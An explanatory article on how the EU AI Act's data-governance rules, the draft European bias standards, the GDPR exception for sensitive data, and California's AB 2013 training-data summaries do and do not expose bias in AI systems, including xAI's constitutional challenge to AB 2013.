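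Small and medium-sized companies will be able to use a simplified form. The original Act already allowed this, and an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), extended the option to somewhat larger companies called small mid-caps. The Commission has to draw up the form, and the fields it chooses will determine how much these companies write about labels and groups.

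National regulators and notified bodies (organisations that governments authorise to check products) can read the file, but the public won't see it. Public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can also get it through the regulator if they need it for their work and already have some reason to suspect the system.

### When the provider checks itself

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider checks its own system, without a notified body, for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, gives employment, credit, education and welfare as examples. Under the procedure, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider examines its own technical file and decides whether the system complies.

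Biometric systems, such as some face-recognition software, face stricter rules. Their providers may check their own systems only if they have fully applied official European standards. Otherwise a notified body must do the check, or the market regulator if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities. AI in a product that already falls under EU safety law, such as a medical device, goes through the procedure for that product, with the requirements of Article 10 added. An outside body will therefore usually examine the data behind a high-risk medical device but not the data behind a hiring tool.

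For a hiring tool, the law therefore guarantees only that the company that wrote the file will read it. This is a serious weakness, because the cost algorithm's developer knew that the label was cost and had apparently seen no problem with it. An outside reader might not have caught the problem either, since the Society of Actuaries' evaluators had also accepted cost as the target. Only a comparison with a separate measure of illness exposed the bias, so an independent test may be more useful than an independent reading of the file.

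A recital of the Act, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, allows providers to use certified firms that verify data governance. The Commission can also extend compulsory outside assessment to the rest of Annex III. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether enough qualified bodies exist to do the work.

Some systems may escape the check, because a provider can declare that its system isn't high-risk even if it is intended for one of the listed uses. The provider must document its reasons before release, and regulators can ask to see them.

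Recent European cases suggest how people find discrimination when they have no access to a system's documentation. Napolitano describes how the campaign group Global Witness investigated Facebook's delivery of job advertisements that did not target either sex. In France, Facebook showed an advertisement for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and one for mechanics to women 6% of the time. The Dutch human rights institute and the French equalities regulator both found this discriminatory in 2025. Meta, Facebook's owner, rejected the French decision and said its algorithms aim to reach the people most interested in an advertisement. Global Witness could measure the imbalance without Facebook's training data, but only once the advertisements were running.

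### Later dates and older systems

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because the standards and national authorities were not ready. The law therefore does not yet require anyone to produce an Article 10 file, and nobody can say from experience whether such files reveal bias.

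Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged to new customers without meeting Article 10. The main exception is for systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

Tying the exemption to the design makes sense for a machine whose safety depends mostly on how it was built, but less sense for a predictive model. As the medical studies found, a model can become less fair when the people it is used on change, even if its design stays the same.

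### European standards for bias tests

Much of what Article 10 means in practice will depend on harmonised standards. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The standards are delayed, and in October 2025 the two bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC (2025), adopted exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026. The first standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, on 14 October 2026, concerns quality management.

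The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft and opened for public comment in October. It will cover bias from both data and the design of algorithms, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project entry at DIN, the German standards body. DIN says a separate project, prEN 18284, began in September 2024 and will define ways to measure whether a dataset is representative, relevant, complete and correct. Two earlier documents deal with data governance and unwanted bias, but *Standardised bias?* says they are technical recommendations, not standards. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that the new legal deadlines are fixed and will apply even if the standards aren't finished.

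According to Napolitano, the draft on bias requires a provider to identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The provider then chooses and justifies a measure of fairness for each risk and, before running any tests, decides how much error it will tolerate. The provider records all this in a "bias profile" in the technical file. This would be a clear improvement on merely stating that a system was "tested for bias", and a company could not quietly relax its limits after seeing the results.

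The choice of measure can still decide whether a system passes. In Napolitano's example, 100 people in blue shoes and 100 in red shoes apply for jobs, and 50 of the first group and 20 of the second are qualified. Now let a tool recommend 80% of the qualified people and 10% of the unqualified people in each group:

| | Blue shoes | Red shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people recommended | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
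| Unqualified people recommended | 5 of 50 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Share of all applicants recommended | 45% | 24% |
| Share of those recommended who are qualified | 40 of 45 (89%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

A provider that compares the tool's true and false positive rates will find no difference, but comparing the last row shows a gap of 22 points. An employer who noticed that gap might distrust every candidate in red shoes. The draft acknowledges that a system cannot optimise all these measures at once and leaves the choice to the provider. Applicants have no right to know in advance which measure the provider chose or why.

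The draft requires tests of the data and the system's output but only recommends testing the system's real-world outcomes. The required tests could therefore miss bias in systems like the cost algorithm, whose output agreed with the recorded spending of both groups.

The way the standards are developed has also drawn criticism. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asks the Commission to make sure the process becomes more open.

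### Counting people whom privacy law protects

A provider can't tell whether its hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing which applicants belong to that minority. But the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, generally prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data. The list of these categories in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* includes racial or ethnic origin, religious belief, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A provider can therefore compare men with women under the ordinary privacy rules, but needs an exception to compare ethnic groups.

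The AI Act has such an exception. Since July 2026 it has been in Article 4a, which replaced a paragraph of Article 10. A company may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and it meets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, such as replacing names with codes.
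- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The exception used to cover only providers of high-risk systems. The amending law extended it to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI. For example, an employer that has bought a hiring tool can now use data on its applicants' ethnicity to test the tool for bias. For these newly covered groups, the exception expressly creates no duty to look for bias. The exception already applies, so providers can start testing before Article 10 binds them.

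Much will depend on how strictly regulators interpret the condition about other data. A company without ethnicity records might guess them from applicants' neighbourhoods (though the guesses could themselves count as sensitive data). Take a tool that recommends 90% of qualified people in the majority and 60% in the minority. If 20% of those whom the company assigns to the minority really belong to the majority, and 5% of those it assigns to the majority belong to the minority, it will measure

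minority: 0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 90% = 66%

majority: 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.5%

The true gap of 30 points then appears to be 22.5, assuming the tool treats wrongly assigned people like the rest of their real group. A company could use a calculation like this to argue that guessing ethnicity is not accurate enough, but it would need to know how often its guesses are wrong, which probably requires some real ethnicity data.

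The conditions on sharing and deletion protect the people in the data but make the results harder to check. An outside auditor can't easily repeat a test on records that the provider was not allowed to share and has since deleted. Small hospitals would also struggle to pool patients' records for a bias test, which needs hundreds of cases, although they could still combine totals.

IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* warns that organisations could abuse such an exception, and that having the data does not mean they will be able to build a non-discriminatory system. It discusses the narrower version of the exception, and abuse is a greater concern now that many more companies can use it. Knowing people's ethnicity also doesn't correct faulty labels.

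### Summaries for the public

Article 53 of the Act requires a public, "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train general-purpose models. The duty began in August 2025, shortly after the European Commission published a template. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* says the summary should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed. It might list the main datasets, such as large databases or archives, and describe the other sources in a narrative. Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025), in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, call this transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail.

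The stated aim is to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise their rights. A list of sources may be enough for a publisher checking whether its archive is included, but a bias reviewer has to know who wrote the material in the archive, what the developer filtered out, and how the model performs for different groups. Some supporters of disclosure had these concerns in mind. In a paper on what the template should require, Open Future (2024) called transparency about data sources essential to accountability and cited the work on datasheets and data statements.

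California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data since 1 January 2026. It covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Companies that fine-tune or substantially modify someone else's model also have to comply (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*). The law contains no penalties, but the state could probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law.

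A summary must cover twelve topics. Four concern rights and privacy: whether the data include protected works, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information or aggregate consumer information. Two cover when the developer collected the data and when it first used them. The other six are the most likely to help someone looking for bias: the sources or owners of the data, the purpose the data serve, the types of data, the number of data points, any cleaning or processing, and any synthetic data.

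| What a bias reviewer would ask | Closest topic in AB 2013 | What the developer can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in the data? | Kinds and number of data points | Any count by group |
| Who labelled the data or rated the answers? | Sources or owners | Their backgrounds, instructions and level of agreement |
| What did the filters remove? | Whether and why the developer cleaned the data | How much they removed from each group |
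| Which model wrote the synthetic data? | Whether the developer used any | The model's name and instructions |
| How well does the system work for each group? | None | All of it |

OpenAI's summary shows how little a developer may publish. According to Popular AI, the summary groups data from across the company's systems into broad sources: public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It also gives 2018 as the approximate start of collection. The mention of human trainers is a small clue to possible bias, because people's preferences can introduce a dialect bias that web text alone would not explain. But to assess that bias, a reviewer would need to know who the trainers were and what OpenAI told them to reward. The categories also don't help a reader choose between two OpenAI models, because they cover many systems together.

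The summary from xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, uses similarly broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material. Someone who read both summaries could reasonably expect both companies' models to reflect the prejudices of the web, but could have guessed that without reading them. The reader still couldn't tell which model treats speakers of African American English worse. Popular AI and other accounts of these summaries don't describe any bias that a reader found by using one. Hofmann and colleagues found the dialect bias in GPT-4 by giving it pairs of texts, before the law required OpenAI to publish anything.

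Voluntary disclosure was no better. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index rates developers on what they make public. In December 2025 it reported that training data remained among the most opaque aspects of AI systems, particularly how companies acquire the data and what characteristics the data have (cited in Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). The index came out just before California's first deadline, so it is a baseline for judging the law, not evidence of the law's effects.

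### Contents and the decisions behind them

Orr argues that longer lists of a dataset's contents would not be enough, because they don't show why the developer included the data. Those reasons determine whose data get in and who bears the harm. For example, AI companies run their own web crawlers, and outsiders don't know how the crawlers choose which pages to collect. Existing research suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Describing the data as "public internet data" in a summary would be accurate but would not reveal which pages the crawler favours.

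Orr also criticises documentation that developers write afterwards, because it makes a messy, improvised process look like a tidy sequence of steps. Readers can't see where someone could have decided differently, so they have little to contest. This supports Gebru and colleagues' advice to read the datasheet questions before collecting data. It is also a reason to value Article 10's requirement to deal with assumptions, at least if providers do so while they can still change their minds.

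Disclosing decisions is better than listing sources for revealing bias, but the effects of some decisions have to be measured. An informed reader could have recognized the cost algorithm's bias from a record of the choice of label. The blocklist for C4, the web text used to train T5, was public, but only a count of the discarded pages showed how unevenly it affected African American English.

### Trade secrets and compelled speech

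The US Constitution may not allow California to require even the present summaries. xAI has sued to block AB 2013, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak about how it builds Grok. xAI also argues that the law is too vague and that having to reveal trade secrets would be an unconstitutional taking of its property. According to Popular AI, the company claims that even a partial account of its sources could reveal to rivals what data to collect.

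California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, and that the state has more freedom to require such statements than other speech. It argues that they help people compare systems and work out where biases or limitations might come from. In July 2026 it told the appeals court that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The state's lawyers add that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

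A federal judge refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. He thought, on the early evidence, that the summaries were probably commercial speech and that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and one of its judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so developers must still publish the summaries. Its ruling will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief, leaving the constitutional questions open.

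California's two main arguments conflict when it comes to bias. A more general summary is less likely to expose a trade secret, but it also gives less information about where a bias comes from. A requirement to publish results for each group might avoid some of this conflict. From a table of error rates by dialect, users would learn much more about how the system treats them, and rivals would learn little about which websites to crawl.
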